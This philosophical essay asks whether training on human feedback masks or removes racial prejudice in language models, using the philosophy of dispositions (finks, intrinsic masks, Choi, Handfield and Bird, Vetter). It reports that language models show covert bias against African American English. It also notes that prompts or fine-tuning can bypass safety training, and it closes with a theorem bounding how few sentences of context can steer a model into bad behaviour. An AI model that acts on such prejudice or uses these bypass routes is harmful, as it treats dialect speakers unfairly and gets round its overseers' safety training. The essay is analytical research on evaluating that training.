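Harding and Sharadin propose a behavioural test of what an output is directed at. The output should change when we alter features of the input that matter to the supposed task, and stay the same when we alter other features. A report of public opinion should depend on whose opinion the prompt asks about, while a judgement of a particular speaker should depend on facts about that speaker. For example, we could add to the prompt that the speaker works two jobs and see whether "lazy" becomes less probable.

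This would help to distinguish a judgement of the speaker from a report about attitudes to the dialect, but not from a prediction of what some writer would say next, because a writer would also take the two jobs into account. Harding and Sharadin accept that behavioural evidence alone may not be enough to decide which description of an output is best.

### One disposition or two

Ryle held that many mental dispositions are multi-track, meaning that they show themselves in several ways. His skater who believes the ice is thin warns others, skates warily, shudders and imagines disasters. *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes*, a later paper by Schwitzgebel, similarly treats racist attitudes as broad patterns of action and reaction. A model's hostility to Black people might likewise show itself in the adjectives it uses and the verdicts it gives, and it might be set off by a racial label, a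 dialect or a surname.

If overt and covert bias are two ways of showing one disposition, a model that still shows covert bias after training has kept part of that disposition. If they are separate dispositions, training may have removed the overt one and left the covert one, without masking anything.

Calling the disposition multi-track doesn't settle the matter, because we can bundle any two dispositions together. A glass marble is disposed to break when struck hard enough and to roll when pushed, but that doesn't make breaking and rolling two expressions of one underlying tendency. A shared causal base would be a better reason to group them. A racial label and AAE may both activate a single representation of Black people, which then makes hostile words more probable. Or the model may instead have learned to connect AAE with "lazy" from texts that mock the dialect, with its representation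 of race playing no part.

Even a shared causal base would not establish masking. Suppose training left the representation and its hostile associations intact, but cut the connection between the word "Black" and that representation. The model would then have no hostile response to the word, and nothing would be blocking such a response. Training would have altered the disposition by making it narrower. Covert bias alone therefore does not show that training masked the overt bias. We also need evidence that the word is still connected to the representation and that something blocks the effect of that connection.

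### The parallel dispute about people

Psychologists measure people's attitudes directly, by asking them, and indirectly, for instance with the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people sort words and pictures into paired categories. Indirect measures sometimes suggest biases that people do not report. One explanation is that people have two separate states. *Belief, willpower, and implicit bias* illustrates this with Jo, whose unconscious biased belief guides her unreflective behaviour while a conscious, unbiased belief guides her planned actions. If bias works this way, arguing somebody out of a conscious prejudice could leave an unconscious one untouched, so any bias that remained would not have to mean that the conscious prejudice was only masked.

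In *What is an Attitude?*, which summarises his chapter "De-Freuding Implicit Attitudes", Machery rejects the division between implicit and explicit attitudes. He argues that attitudes are traits, like honesty. An attitude is a broad disposition to behave and think in ways that express something positive or negative. It depends on many mental states and processes, including associations, beliefs, emotions and self-control, but is not identical to any of them. The distinction between implicit and explicit applies to those states, not to the trait. If someone sincerely thinks he is brave but behaves like a coward, we say that he is wrong about himself, not that he has an "implicit cowardice".

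This seems to favour treating overt and covert bias as one disposition, which overt prompts measure badly. But Machery's view supports masking less than it appears to, because he includes self-control among the things an attitude depends on. If training adds something to a model that works like self-control, it changes the basis of the trait, and so may change the trait itself rather than just mask it.

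Machery has since become more sceptical of the indirect measures. In *Anomalies in implicit attitudes research* (2021), he gives a pessimistic assessment of their validity, reliability and power to predict behaviour. In a Daily Nous guest post, *Implicit Attitudes, Science, and Philosophy*, he writes that there is no evidence that whatever they measure affects behaviour. Matched guise probing is an indirect measure too, so we should ask similar questions about it. A researcher can at least repeat a prompt on the same weights without any memory of earlier trials affecting the result. However, GPT-3.5's adjective scores agreed poorly between the translated and untranslated tweets, which is also a reliability problem.

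Schwitzgebel defends a third position with the example of Juliet, a white philosophy professor. She has studied the evidence and argues sincerely that all races are equally intelligent. Yet on the first day of term the Black students never look bright to her, and an insightful comment surprises her more when it comes from one of them. This affects her grading. Schwitzgebel thinks that neither "yes" nor "no" is the right answer to whether she believes the races are intellectually equal, because she has only some of the dispositions that make up the belief.

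He compares her with his computer, which rarely crashes unless he has recently printed something. It is stable enough for his son to play games on a plane, but not for a friend who wants to print her dissertation. The most accurate way to answer "Is it stable?" is to describe when it crashes.

Other philosophers give simpler answers about such cases. Aaron Zimmerman and Tamar Gendler hold that people like Juliet believe what they sincerely judge, while David Hunter holds that they believe what their behaviour expresses. We face a similar choice with a model that responds favourably to "Black" and unfavourably to AAE. We could go by its response to "Black" and say it has lost its prejudice, or go by its response to AAE and say it is still prejudiced "underneath".

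Schwitzgebel rejects both simple answers, but he finds Hunter's appealing. Juliet spends little time reflecting on racial equality, and her grading affects her students.

This reason is weaker for a model. Juliet's racist reactions are spontaneous and persist despite her considered judgement, so it makes some sense to say they are what she believes "deep down". A model computes its responses to "Black" and to African American English by running the text through the same layers, so neither response is obviously more spontaneous than the other. Models that write out their reasoning before answering are more like Juliet, because we can compare their answers with and without that reasoning. We may still have good reason to care more about the dialect response if it affects more people, but that wouldn't make it deeper.

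If Schwitzgebel is right, there may be no yes-or-no answer to whether the model is still prejudiced. But there is one to whether it gives "lazy" a higher probability after text in African American English than after the same content in Standard American English, at least once we have specified the prompts.

### Knowing a stereotype and acting on it

A model may need to know a stereotype to recognise it. Software that moderates comments should detect racist jokes that never mention race, and a model that helps a historian should be able to list the traits in the 1933 study. If removing a prejudice meant removing all knowledge of the stereotype, a model would become worse at both tasks. We should therefore distinguish the disposition to apply a stereotype from the capability to produce or identify it.

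Harding and Sharadin offer a conditional analysis of capabilities. Roughly, a model can do something if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". More exactly:

*Model M is able to do X if and only if there are some background conditions in which the following holds reliably across suitable queries: if M's output is best explained by its being directed at doing X, then M succeeds in doing X.*

"Trying" to do X here means that aiming at X is the best explanation of the output, which is what the behavioural test was for. It doesn't imply will or intention. If we instruct a model to answer "57" to everything and then ask for 23 + 34, it gives the right answer without trying to add. The requirement of reliability excludes luck, so a program that picks every token at random doesn't count as able to write a racist speech just because it has some chance of printing one.

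On this analysis, training on human feedback mostly leaves a model able to produce hate speech but makes it less likely to try. Harding and Sharadin point out that such training involves few updates compared with earlier training, that developers penalise large departures from the original outputs, and that further fine-tuning or a clever prompt can easily undo or bypass its effects. They acknowledge that if training worked so well that no prompt could make the model try, we would probably say it had lost the ability, even though it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried.

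It is often easier to support the claim that training has masked a capability than that it has masked a disposition. A model has a capability if there are some conditions in which it would succeed when it tried. Prejudice is a disposition, and it concerns what the model does when nobody has asked for prejudice, for instance when it ranks job applicants. If a user finds a prompt that makes the model write a racist speech, we learn that it can write one, but not whether it would rank an applicant lower because of her dialect. Conversely, a model might rank speakers of African American English lower and yet be unable to describe the stereotype behind the ranking.

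### A template for the claim

A masking claim that somebody could test would have this form:

*Before training, X was disposed to produce M in response to C, compared with C′, in contexts K, because of causal base B. After training, X produces M less in those contexts. B is still present and C can still engage it, but F blocks the result.*

X is what has the disposition, C′ is the stimulus used for comparison, and F is what supposedly masks the disposition. The dialect case needs separate statements for overt and covert bias, because only the claim about overt bias involves a mask.

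| Part of the claim | Overt bias masked | Covert bias unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Bearer (X) | The weights of one model, before and after training on human feedback | The same |
| Stimulus (C) | A prompt that names Black people | A text in AAE, with no mention of race |
| Comparison (C′) | The same prompt naming white people | The same content in SAE |
| Contexts (K) | Several sentence frames, with no request to play a role or report other people's views | The same |
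| Manifestation (M) | Less favourable adjectives or harsher decisions, by more than a stated amount | The same |
| Effect of training | The response is blocked, but its causal base and the link from the racial label remain | The gap between AAE and SAE stays within a stated margin |
| Evidence against | The hostile response returns no more readily than in a comparable model that never had it | The gap shrinks by more than the stated margin |

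We can test the statement about covert bias by measuring outputs before and after training. Testing the statement about overt bias also requires evidence about B and F, which the dialect study does not identify.

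## Whether a mask can lie in the model's own weights

Anyone who claims that a disposition is masked has to identify what blocks the response. The packing in Johnston's example is separate from the cup, but fine-tuning changes the same weights that supposedly have the prejudice. So if training on human feedback masked a prejudice, either an object can contain a mask for one of its own dispositions, which philosophers call an intrinsic mask, or the prejudice belongs to a component of the model and the rest of the model blocks it from outside.

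Philosophers disagree about whether intrinsic masks and intrinsic finks are possible. They took up the question because it affects theories of free will, desire and rule-following, but it also affects how we describe training. If intrinsic masks are impossible, a model whose weights prevent hostile answers is not disposed to give them, and "masked" is the wrong word for what training did to it.

### A triangle and a glass that change when tested

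Sungho Choi, the best-known opponent of intrinsic finks, starts with the case of a triangular object. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, the object has another intrinsic property that would turn it into a rectangle if someone started to count its corners. The object is triangular now, even though anyone who counted its corners would get four.

A glass could have the microstructure of an ordinary fragile glass and another intrinsic property that would destroy this microstructure if anything struck the glass. Choi says that such a glass is not fragile. If he is right, dispositions differ from properties such as shape, because an object can be triangular even if it contains something that would remove its triangularity when tested.

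The example won't persuade anyone who thinks the glass is fragile, but Choi also has an account of how we make such judgements. Handfield, in *Unfinkable dispositions*, sets out the two tests it involves. We ask whether the object would respond if the stimulus occurred, and whether an exact duplicate, under the same laws of nature, clearly has the disposition. The glass that Lewis's sorcerer protects fails the first test but passes the second, because a duplicate with no sorcerer nearby is clearly fragile. The self-altering glass fails both, because each of its duplicates contains the same safeguard.

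Handfield suggests, as an explanation, that when we call something fragile we are talking about its overall intrinsic state, which includes any built-in safeguard. He presents this as a claim about how we use the word "disposition", and warns against picturing a physical contest in which the safeguard defeats the fragility.

Lewis's reformed analysis gives the opposite answer, because it requires only that the object have *some* intrinsic property that, if kept, would cause the object to break. The microstructure is such a property, so the self-altering glass counts as fragile. The disagreement is therefore about whether a disposition depends on one property of an object or on all of them together. However, Lewis's requirement that the object keep the property helps no more with intrinsic masks than with ordinary ones.

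### Lactase, uranium and milk

Handfield and Bird, in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, extend the case against intrinsic finks to intrinsic masks. They argue against C. B. Martin and John Heil, who propose that a disposition to give correct sums makes it true that someone means addition by "plus", and that finks or masks explain the person's mistakes. But many mistakes come from the person. Saul, for example, has silence, coffee, pencils and paper, and he still forgets to carry. If his poor memory masks a disposition to add correctly, the mask is intrinsic.

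To show why they doubt this, Handfield and Bird compare two milk drinkers. Joon is lactose intolerant, so he adds lactase, the enzyme that breaks down lactose, to his drink. He is still lactose intolerant, and the enzyme is an antidote. Jim's body makes its own lactase, and we say that he isn't lactose intolerant, rather than that he is intolerant and has a natural antidote. The enzyme has the same effect in both men, but only Jim's is part of his own body.

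Whether a system has a disposition depends on what we count as part of the system. A uranium pile above critical mass is disposed to melt down. Boron rods hang above it, and a fail-safe mechanism drops them into the pile if radiation rises. The uranium by itself keeps this disposition throughout. The uranium and the raised rods together also have it, but finkishly, because the mechanism would rearrange them. The uranium, rods and mechanism together don't have it.

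Michael Fara objects with the case of someone who gets a stomach-ache from eating lemons but has just drunk some milk. For the next few minutes a lemon would do no harm, but Fara thinks the person is still disposed to get the stomach-ache. Handfield and Bird aren't sure that milk lining the stomach is an intrinsic feature of the person just because it is inside them, since a man sitting in his office is not an intrinsic feature of the office. Still, they are willing to grant the case and narrow their claim to relatively permanent safeguards. Fara concedes that the disposition would be gone if surgeons altered the person's digestive tract so that it coped with acid.

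Fine-tuning is more like the surgery than the milk, because the weights keep their new values until somebody trains the model again, while an instruction in the prompt is more like the milk. A block in the weights can be permanent even if it acts in only a few conversations, just as Handfield and Bird treat Saul's poor memory as permanent although it matters only for some sums. So by Fara's own standard, a block that training has put into the weights removes the disposition.

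Handfield and Bird assume that the dispositions in question are deterministic. They find it much less implausible that one object could have two *probabilistic* dispositions with incompatible manifestations. So a language model that answers some prompts contemptuously and similar ones respectfully could be disposed to do both.

### The strong man and the bird

Clarke, in *Intrinsic finks* (2008), defends intrinsic finks with the example of a strong man who acquires an intrinsic property that saps his strength whenever he touches a heavy object. He can no longer lift anything heavy, but until he touches such an object he still has whatever made him strong. So it seems right to say that he is strong and would lose his strength if he tried to use it.

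Choi replies that this reasoning would attribute masked dispositions to too many things. Aluminium has the kind of microstructure that disposes other metals to rust, but a dense layer of oxide forms on it and prevents further oxidation. A healthy bird has a weight that would make most things fall, but it flies. If the strong man is still strong, we should apparently also say that aluminium has a masked disposition to rust and a healthy bird has one to fall. Clarke answers that we needn't treat all these cases alike, and Choi asks for a principle that separates them.

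Kittle (2015), in *Powers opposed and intrinsic finks*, argues that even a phrase such as "disposed to break when dropped" does not pick out a single disposition until we add the circumstances. His example is Ally, a metallurgist who sorts metal rods in a laboratory at 10 to 20 kelvin. A rod that she classes there as disposed to break when dropped would be classed differently in her kitchen, though the rod itself hasn't changed. Wherever it is, the rod is disposed to break when dropped in extreme cold, but not when dropped at room temperature. Similarly, a bird is disposed to fall in a vacuum. Calling it disposed to fall sounds absurd only if we have in mind the circumstances in which it would fly.

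Dispositions also differ in strength. An irascible man may lose his temper only half the time. Suppose a bird must fly in at least 90 per cent of cases to count as disposed to fly. A bird that meets this standard falls in at most 10 per cent of those cases, so it can also be disposed to fall in the same circumstances only if a rate that low is enough. Weaker dispositions can coexist more easily. Clarke remembers breaking free of the defenders in a childhood game of American football and then dropping the ball. Kittle suggests that the boy might count as disposed to score if he would do so in 30 per cent of such runs, and as disposed to drop the ball if he would do that in 20 per cent. He could then have both dispositions, and on this occasion the disposition to drop the ball masked the disposition to score. According to Kittle, we can't attribute two opposing dispositions to an object if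 both are strong and the circumstances for one are the same as, or fall within, those for the other.

In *Against Intrinsic Interferers*, Choi (2017) argues that this attempt fails and that no principled distinction is in sight. Choi (2019) still describes the debate as ongoing in *Reverse‐Cycle Intrinsic Finks*.

Even if Kittle is right, his principle gives limited support to the claim that training masked a prejudice. Suppose training reduced the share of relevant prompts that get a hostile answer from 40 per cent to 15. The model could then be disposed to give both hostile and fair answers, with the disposition to fairness partly masking the disposition to hostility. But if the share fell to one in ten thousand, the model could count as disposed to hostility in those circumstances only by a standard so low that almost any model would meet it. The more effective the training, the harder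 it is to describe the result as a mask. We could instead choose circumstances in which hostile answers are still common, such as role-play, but the disposition to give them there would be a different one, and it would not be masked.

### Ashwell's argument from duplicates

Ashwell, in *Superficial dispositionalism* (2010), argues that anyone who accepts finks and masks should accept intrinsic ones, and so should anyone who thinks that standard examples of dispositions are intrinsic. The second claim is awkward for Choi, because his test using duplicates assumes that the standard examples are intrinsic.

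The difficulty arises when something outside an object disables the safeguard inside it. The glass described earlier has a safeguard that would remove its brittle structure if it were struck. Suppose a sorcerer beside it would suppress that safeguard at the first touch. If struck, the glass would then keep its brittle structure and shatter like any other glass, so it seems fragile. Removing the sorcerer changes nothing intrinsic to the glass, so if fragility is intrinsic, the glass is fragile on its own too, despite the safeguard. Choi could say that the glass is fragile only with the sorcerer nearby, but then fragility would not be intrinsic.

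A defender of Choi can reply that the sorcerer would make the glass fragile, as the electro-fink would make a dead wire live, so the glass would break without having been fragile beforehand. But the structure that breaks the glass was there all along, whereas the dead wire has no current-producing property until the electro-fink supplies it. I think this favours Ashwell, but only because we know how the glass works. If we knew only that the glass would shatter with the sorcerer present and survive without him, we could not say whether he removes an obstacle or supplies a missing cause.

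We face the same uncertainty when a fine-tuned model gives fair answers until a user finds a prompt that brings back the hostile ones. The weights are the same in both conversations. The prompt may disable something in the weights that suppresses hostile answers, or it may supply something the weights lack, such as a description of a bigot to imitate.

### Dispositions as contributions

A more recent account accepts intrinsic masks without requiring a special rule for them. It treats having a disposition as making a *contribution*: exerting an influence towards some outcome, which other influences may counteract. To apply it, we choose one intrinsic property of the object, P, and consider all the situations, consistent with the laws of nature, in which something in the object's place has P. Everything else can vary, including the rest of the object. The definition is then roughly this:

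*x is disposed to M when C if and only if x has some intrinsic property P such that, among the possible situations in which something in x's place has P and C occurs, that thing does M in a large enough proportion.*

How large a proportion is enough depends on the context in which we are speaking.

Ashwell's example of a poisonous berry with an indigestible skin shows how part of an object can mask the object's own disposition. People can swallow the berry safely while the skin is whole. But many possible things share the chemistry of its flesh and have no such skin, and these would harm anyone who ate them. The berry is therefore poisonous, and its own skin masks the poison.

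The account also explains how someone can have opposing dispositions without contradiction. John has long tended to ramble when he is nervous, and he now stops himself by constant effort. Many of the possible people who share his tendency ramble when nervous, but far fewer of those who also share his resolve do. So John has a disposition to ramble and a disposition to stop himself, and the second undermines the first.

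Choi objects that, on such a view, dispositions are everywhere. Suppose scientists discovered that every grain of rice contains a lethal compound and its antidote, so thoroughly mixed that nothing ordinarily separates them. On the contribution view, rice would be poisonous. Choi thinks this defeats the purpose of calling things poisonous, which is to tell people what they can safely eat.

A supporter of the view can reply that we usually want to know what a thing would do with all its intrinsic properties in place. A host who tells guests that the rice is not poisonous is talking about the rice as a whole, and is right. A chemist who plans to make an extract from the rice has reason to care about the compound. This reply seems good to me, and people's interests in models differ in the same way. An employer who uses a model unchanged needs to know how the whole model treats applicants, but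 a developer who plans to train it further also needs to know what that training might release.

A more technical problem is that there are infinitely many possible situations, so we need some way to say what proportion of them end in breakage or poisoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same problem for Manley and Wasserman's analysis, which also relies on proportions.

### Three readings of a block in the weights

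Suppose that before training, a network scores a hostile word 2 points higher after a prompt that names Black people than after the same prompt naming white people, and that training reduces this gap to zero. The old association might still add 2 points while a new mechanism subtracts 2, or training might have removed the association. The network would give the same answers to these prompts in either case.

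On Choi's view, neither model is disposed to favour the hostile word after these prompts. Finding the two cancelling mechanisms would show how the first model avoids the response, not that it has a masked disposition to give it. A disposition would be masked only if something outside the weights, such as an instruction or a filter, blocked it. Someone who holds this view can still say that the first model would become hostile if somebody disabled one mechanism, which is often what worries people when they call a prejudice masked.

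On the contribution view, the first model may have the disposition, and an investigator would need to find a property that still favours the hostile response and something that opposes it. Choosing the property, P, is harder for a network than for a berry. A berry's flesh would be poisonous in almost any surroundings, but an association inside a network affects the output only because later layers use it in the right way. If we let all the other weights vary, the network would nearly always produce gibberish. So P has to include most of the network and leave out only the block.

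An investigator who is free to delete any weights could probably find some deletion that makes even a fair model produce insults. The investigator therefore needs a reason to treat the deleted weights as a block, other than that deleting them gives the expected result.

Defenders of intrinsic finks have suggested that an object has a finked disposition if it contains a part that we would ordinarily expect to confer the disposition, and if we could remove the safeguard without adding anything to the object. This test works for an electrified robot with a cut-out switch that disconnects its battery when someone touches it. We can unscrew the switch, and the charged battery that remains would electrocute people. But it is unclear what counts as removing something from a set of weights. Lowering a weight from 0.3 to 0.1 is no more a removal than raising it back would be. We could talk about removing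 a mechanism instead, but we would first need evidence that the network contains a separate one.

The remaining possibility is that a component has the disposition and the rest of the model masks it from outside the component. Even Choi could accept this, because the mask would not be intrinsic to the component. Handfield and Bird consider a similar proposal about addition. A pocket calculator with a ten-digit display can't give the answer to a very long sum, but we might say that its processor can add any two numbers and that the display and memory merely prevent it from doing so.

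They find several problems with attributing the disposition to a component instead of the whole system. A calculator's processor without memory would only add pairs of single digits, and it takes the whole calculator to turn those results into the sum of two long numbers. Likewise, a component of a language model only turns one pattern of activity into another, and the investigator has to show how this would lead the whole model to give a hostile answer, such as calling someone lazy. Some limitations may also lie within the component, just as the part of the brain that does the adding is itself made of tissue that decays. If the same weights carry both the association and the block, choosing a smaller bearer only moves the intrinsic mask into the component.

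There must also be a reason to let this component, and not some larger part, determine what the model is disposed to do. Without one, anyone can find an intact old model inside a new one by simple arithmetic:

*weights after training = weights before training + change*

A trained network's weights always equal its old weights plus the change made by training, even if training completely destroyed the old association. This sum therefore can't show that the association survives as a component behind a block. Developers sometimes store the change as a separate file, called an adapter, which software adds to the original weights when the model runs. Leaving out the adapter restores the original model, but this shows only that the developer kept a copy. For the component reading to mean anything, the association and the block must be distinct parts of what the trained network does when it runs.

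The views also differ over training that makes the prejudice narrower without blocking it:

| What training did | Choi's view | Contribution view | Component view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the association and its link to the word "Black", and added a mechanism that cancels the effect | The model no longer has the disposition | The model may have the disposition, and the new mechanism masks it | The association has a disposition, and the rest of the model masks it |
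| Kept the association but cut its link to the word | The model no longer has the disposition | The model no longer has the disposition to respond to the word | The association keeps its disposition, but the word doesn't trigger it and nothing masks it |
| Took the association apart | The model no longer has the disposition | The model no longer has the disposition | The component's disposition is gone |

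All the entries concern the response to a racial label, not to a dialect.

### Identical weights with different histories

The order of training can't establish that a model's older prejudice remains underneath what it learned from human feedback, though people often picture feedback as a layer on top. Suppose one laboratory trains a model on prejudiced text and then uses human feedback to stop the hostile answers. Another laboratory, by a very unlikely coincidence, reaches exactly the same weights by training on carefully chosen text from the start. If both laboratories use the same architecture and software, their models assign the same probabilities in every context, through the same internal steps.

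If the dispositions of the weights are intrinsic, the two models have the same dispositions. Either both models have a prejudice masked by something in their weights or neither does, even though the second laboratory never trained a prejudiced model and then corrected it.

Handfield accepts that some dispositions are not intrinsic. Whether a soldier is vulnerable may depend on his armour, and the weight an object is disposed to register on a scale depends on the gravitational field. But these dispositions depend on present surroundings, so they give us no reason to think that two objects alike in themselves and in their surroundings could have different dispositions because they have different pasts.

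Turyn (2026), in *Masked Abilities and the Four-Case Manipulation Argument*, argues that whether a disposition manifests depends partly on history. Turyn imagines two identical fragile glasses that fall at the same moment. One is in protective styrofoam, but a character called the Hater of Styrofoam stamps on it as it lands. The other has no protection and breaks because it is fragile. Even if they break in exactly the same way, only the second breaking manifests fragility. The relevant history is how each breaking came about, and it does not affect how fragile the glasses were. Two copies of a model that process the same prompt go through the same steps, so a difference in their training histories cannot make only one of the responses manifest a disposition.

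If one mechanism makes a hostile answer more likely and another makes it less likely, why should we call the first the model's disposition and the second a mask, instead of the other way round? Handfield and Bird call this the privileging problem. The argument from identical weights also means we can't answer that the hostile mechanism came first. A better answer would point to an asymmetry in the present network. If the second mechanism becomes active only when the first does, and does nothing except cancel its effect, it is reasonable to call it a block.

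Handfield and Bird suggest that evolution might help to solve the problem for brains, since it could explain what a part of the brain is for. We could similarly ask what training selected each mechanism in a network to do. A mechanism's purpose would then depend partly on its history, so two identical networks might have mechanisms with different purposes, though the networks would still have the same dispositions.

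Training history is nevertheless useful evidence about the weights. If a developer made only small changes to a prejudiced model, the old association is more likely to have survived than if the developer trained a new model from scratch. We also need history to say that *training* masked the prejudice. A berry's skin masks its poison even though the poison may never have been without a skin, but training masked the prejudice only if an earlier model showed it and later training produced the block. A saved copy of the earlier model can show whether it was prejudiced, but whether the later model contains a block depends on that model's weights.

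## Whether a context-dependent model has an underlying disposition

The weights of a language model determine the probability *p(M | c)* that the model will give a certain response *M* in any context *c* it could receive, including contexts that nobody will ever type. These probabilities form a function of *c*.

Suppose a trained model responds fairly when a prompt names Black people and harshly when a text is in African American English. The model's input-output function already includes both behaviors, so someone who says the model has an *underlying* prejudice must mean something more. They could mean that harsh responses are common across all the relevant contexts, that the model could easily give one, that it gives them in some normal context, or that a single mechanism produces them all. A model can be prejudiced in one of these senses but not in another.

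### The share of contexts

In *On linking dispositions and conditionals* (2008), Manley and Wasserman connect each disposition with many conditionals instead of one:

*x is disposed to M when C if and only if x would M in a suitable proportion of C-cases.*

A C-case is a specific way the stimulus can occur, such as a drop from exactly one metre onto a floor of a certain hardness. Manley and Wasserman imagine a sturdy concrete block that breaks only if it lands on one corner, at just the right angle and with the right force. The block would break in that C-case, but it isn't fragile. Conversely, a crystal glass that would survive one unusual kind of drop is still fragile.

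In *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, Vetter points out a difficulty with objects that behave probabilistically. Suppose an object has a 99 per cent chance of breaking whenever it is dropped. If "would break" means "would break without exception", there is no case of dropping in which this object would break, so it doesn't count as fragile. Vetter's solution is to specify each case so fully that it includes whether the object breaks, and then to count the outcomes.

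Language models are like this object, because the softmax never makes a response certain. For a model, counting outcomes amounts to taking an average:

*overall rate = Σ_c w(c) · p(M | c)*

Here *w(c)* is the weight we give to context *c*, and the weights add up to one. The average can hide how much the behavior varies between contexts. A model that gives a hostile answer a fifth of the time in every context has the same overall rate as one that always gives a hostile answer in contexts carrying a fifth of the total weight and never does in the rest.

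We also have to choose the weights. Giving every possible context the same weight would be useless, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10^470 contexts of 100 tokens, and nearly all of them are gibberish. A more natural choice is to weight contexts by how often users produce them, but then the result depends on the users.

Here is an invented example. Before training, a model responds negatively to 40 per cent of prompts that name Black people and to 68 per cent of texts in AAE. After training, the rates are 5 and 70 per cent. To keep things simple, suppose that it never responds negatively to the matching prompts about white people or in SAE, and that every relevant context either names race or uses dialect, but not both. The overall rate then depends on the share of contexts that name race:

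| Share of contexts that name race | Overall rate before training | Overall rate after training | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.428 | 0.115 | −73% |
| 50% | 0.540 | 0.375 | −31% |
| 30% | 0.596 | 0.505 | −15% |
| 5% | 0.666 | 0.668 | +0.2% |

The model and the training are the same throughout. If 90 per cent of contexts name race, training seems to have nearly removed the prejudice, and if 30 per cent do, it seems to have barely changed the model. The disagreement is sharper if we call a model prejudiced when its overall rate is above 0.5. By that standard, the model was never prejudiced if 90 per cent of contexts name race, training removed the prejudice if 50 per cent do, and the model is still prejudiced if 30 per cent do.

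An employer who knows what its applicants write can weight the contexts to match, which makes the overall rate useful. But that rate depends on the users as well as the model. Two firms could run identical copies and get different rates, so if dispositions are intrinsic, the models' dispositions can't explain the difference.

### How easily the response could occur

Another proposal defines dispositions without a stimulus. Vetter notes in *Dispositions without Conditionals* that words such as "fragile" and "soluble" specify only the manifestation, and that dictionaries define them with "can", "capable of" or "easily", not with "if". On this view, to be fragile is to be able to break easily. To decide whether something can break, we hold its intrinsic constitution fixed and vary its surroundings. This suits language models well, because we can hold the weights fixed and vary the context.

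Vetter distinguishes "fragile" from "breakable". A steel bridge that breaks once was breakable, but it may not have been fragile. Similarly, one hostile answer shows only that a model can give one, which tells us almost nothing, because every model has some chance of producing any insult. A claim about underlying prejudice therefore has to be about how easily the model produces hostile answers.

Vetter measures ease by the proportion of cases in which the manifestation occurs, so we again need to weight the cases. The proportion can be very small. Vetter suggests that a champagne glass, which spends most of its time on a shelf, might break in under 1 per cent of all the situations it could be in, compared with perhaps 70 per cent of drops. Most requests to a chatbot are about topics such as recipes and spreadsheets, so even a very prejudiced model would show its prejudice in few of them,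 and we should compare how often it does so with how often another model does.

The variety of circumstances in which a disposition manifests may matter as well as the frequency. Vetter's example is Ann, who gets angry whenever anyone shouts at her but never otherwise, and Betty, who sometimes gets angry when people shout at her, stare at her or politely ask her to wait. Even if they get angry equally often, we would call Betty more irascible. Vetter therefore suggests counting manifestations within a finite set of cases whose circumstances vary as much as possible.

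By this standard, training made the model in the example more like Ann. It used to respond negatively to both racial labels and dialect, and now it does so almost only to dialect, so its prejudice is less varied. The improvement is large if we count AAE as one circumstance and each of ten racial labels as another, but much smaller if we count each grammatical feature of AAE separately.

### A default context

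People also use "underlying" to mean what a model does by default, when nobody has told it how to behave. This resembles the attempt to define fragility by what happens under standard conditions.

A model's default context is hard to identify. An empty context mentions no race and contains no dialect, so it can't trigger the response. A bare question is no better, because GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 may treat it as different kinds of task. The developer's system prompt doesn't provide a single default either, because developers change their prompts and one model may run in many products.

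Even if everyone agreed on a default context, it would be a poor place to look for a masked prejudice. Developers have good reason to train on ordinary-looking prompts, so we should expect a mask to work best there. We also can't define the default as whatever context has no mask, because we would need to know what the masks are before we could find the default.

Vetter has a more general objection to defining ease by closeness to some normal situation. Whatever situation we choose as normal, we can imagine a block that breaks there and almost nowhere else. By this definition, the block would count as more fragile than a champagne glass that survives the normal situation but breaks in many slightly less normal ones. Likewise, a model hostile only in the default context would count as more prejudiced than one hostile in almost every context except the default.

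We could look for what stays the same across many contexts instead of choosing one. *EigenBench* does this by treating the share of variance explained by the model as evidence of dispositions that persist across prompts. That is a reasonable use of "disposition", but the share, like the overall rate, depends on the choice of prompts.

### A shared causal base

The remaining possibility is that "underlying" refers to what Lewis calls a causal base, here a mechanism in the network that produces the hostile responses. Describing this mechanism adds information that the function from contexts to probabilities leaves out, because two networks can assign the same probabilities in every context but compute them differently. Whether the mechanism exists also doesn't depend on how often users name race.

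We can't tell from the four rates in the invented example whether labels and dialect ever shared a mechanism. Even if they did, we can't tell whether training blocked the response to labels or cut the link between labels and the mechanism.

Researchers have a mathematical model with a similar structure, in which fixed components lie behind behaviour that varies with context. Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a language model's output as a mixture of two sources of text, one ill-behaved and one well-behaved. If *P(s)* is the probability that the model, given no prompt, produces the text *s*, they assume that

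*P(s) = α · P₋(s) + (1 − α) · P₊(s)*

*P₋* is the ill-behaved component, *P₊* is the well-behaved one, and α is the weight of *P₋* before the model has any context. The motivation for using two components is that training text comes from many sources, some more hostile than others, which we can sort into two groups.

A context changes the weights of the components. After the model has received *s*, the weight of *P₋* is

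*α · P₋(s) / [α · P₋(s) + (1 − α) · P₊(s)]*

Suppose α is 1 per cent and the context is a thousand times more probable under *P₋* than under *P₊*. The weight of *P₋* then rises from 1 per cent to about 91 per cent, and the model behaves mostly like *P₋*, although neither component has changed.

Wolf and colleagues prove a theorem about such mixtures. They give each sentence a behaviour score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and make three assumptions:

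1. α is greater than zero.
2. After any context, the expected score of *P₋* is at most γ, which is a negative number.
3. *P₋* stays distinguishable from *P₊*. Each further sentence drawn from *P₋* raises the logarithm of *P₋(s)/P₊(s)* by more than β on average, where β is positive.

It follows that, for any ε above zero, some context brings the expected score of the whole model below γ + ε. The number of sentences needed is at most about

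*(1/β) · [log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4]*

α appears inside a logarithm because each sentence from *P₋* multiplies the odds in favour of *P₋* by a factor of roughly *e*^β. If α is one in a million, β is 5 and ε is 0.1, four sentences are enough. Making α a thousand times smaller adds fewer than one and a half sentences to the bound. So if the assumptions hold, training that only lowers α makes bad behaviour rare at first but leaves it within reach.

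The second assumption excludes some models that sometimes behave badly. A model that insults people at random in one sentence out of a thousand, whatever the context, can always produce an insult, but it has no ill-behaved component of the required kind. Such a component would insult people in more than half of its sentences, and the probability that the random model produces a long text like that shrinks towards zero as the text gets longer, so no fixed α above zero is small enough to satisfy the assumption. The theorem therefore applies to models in which bad behaviour, once established, tends to continue.

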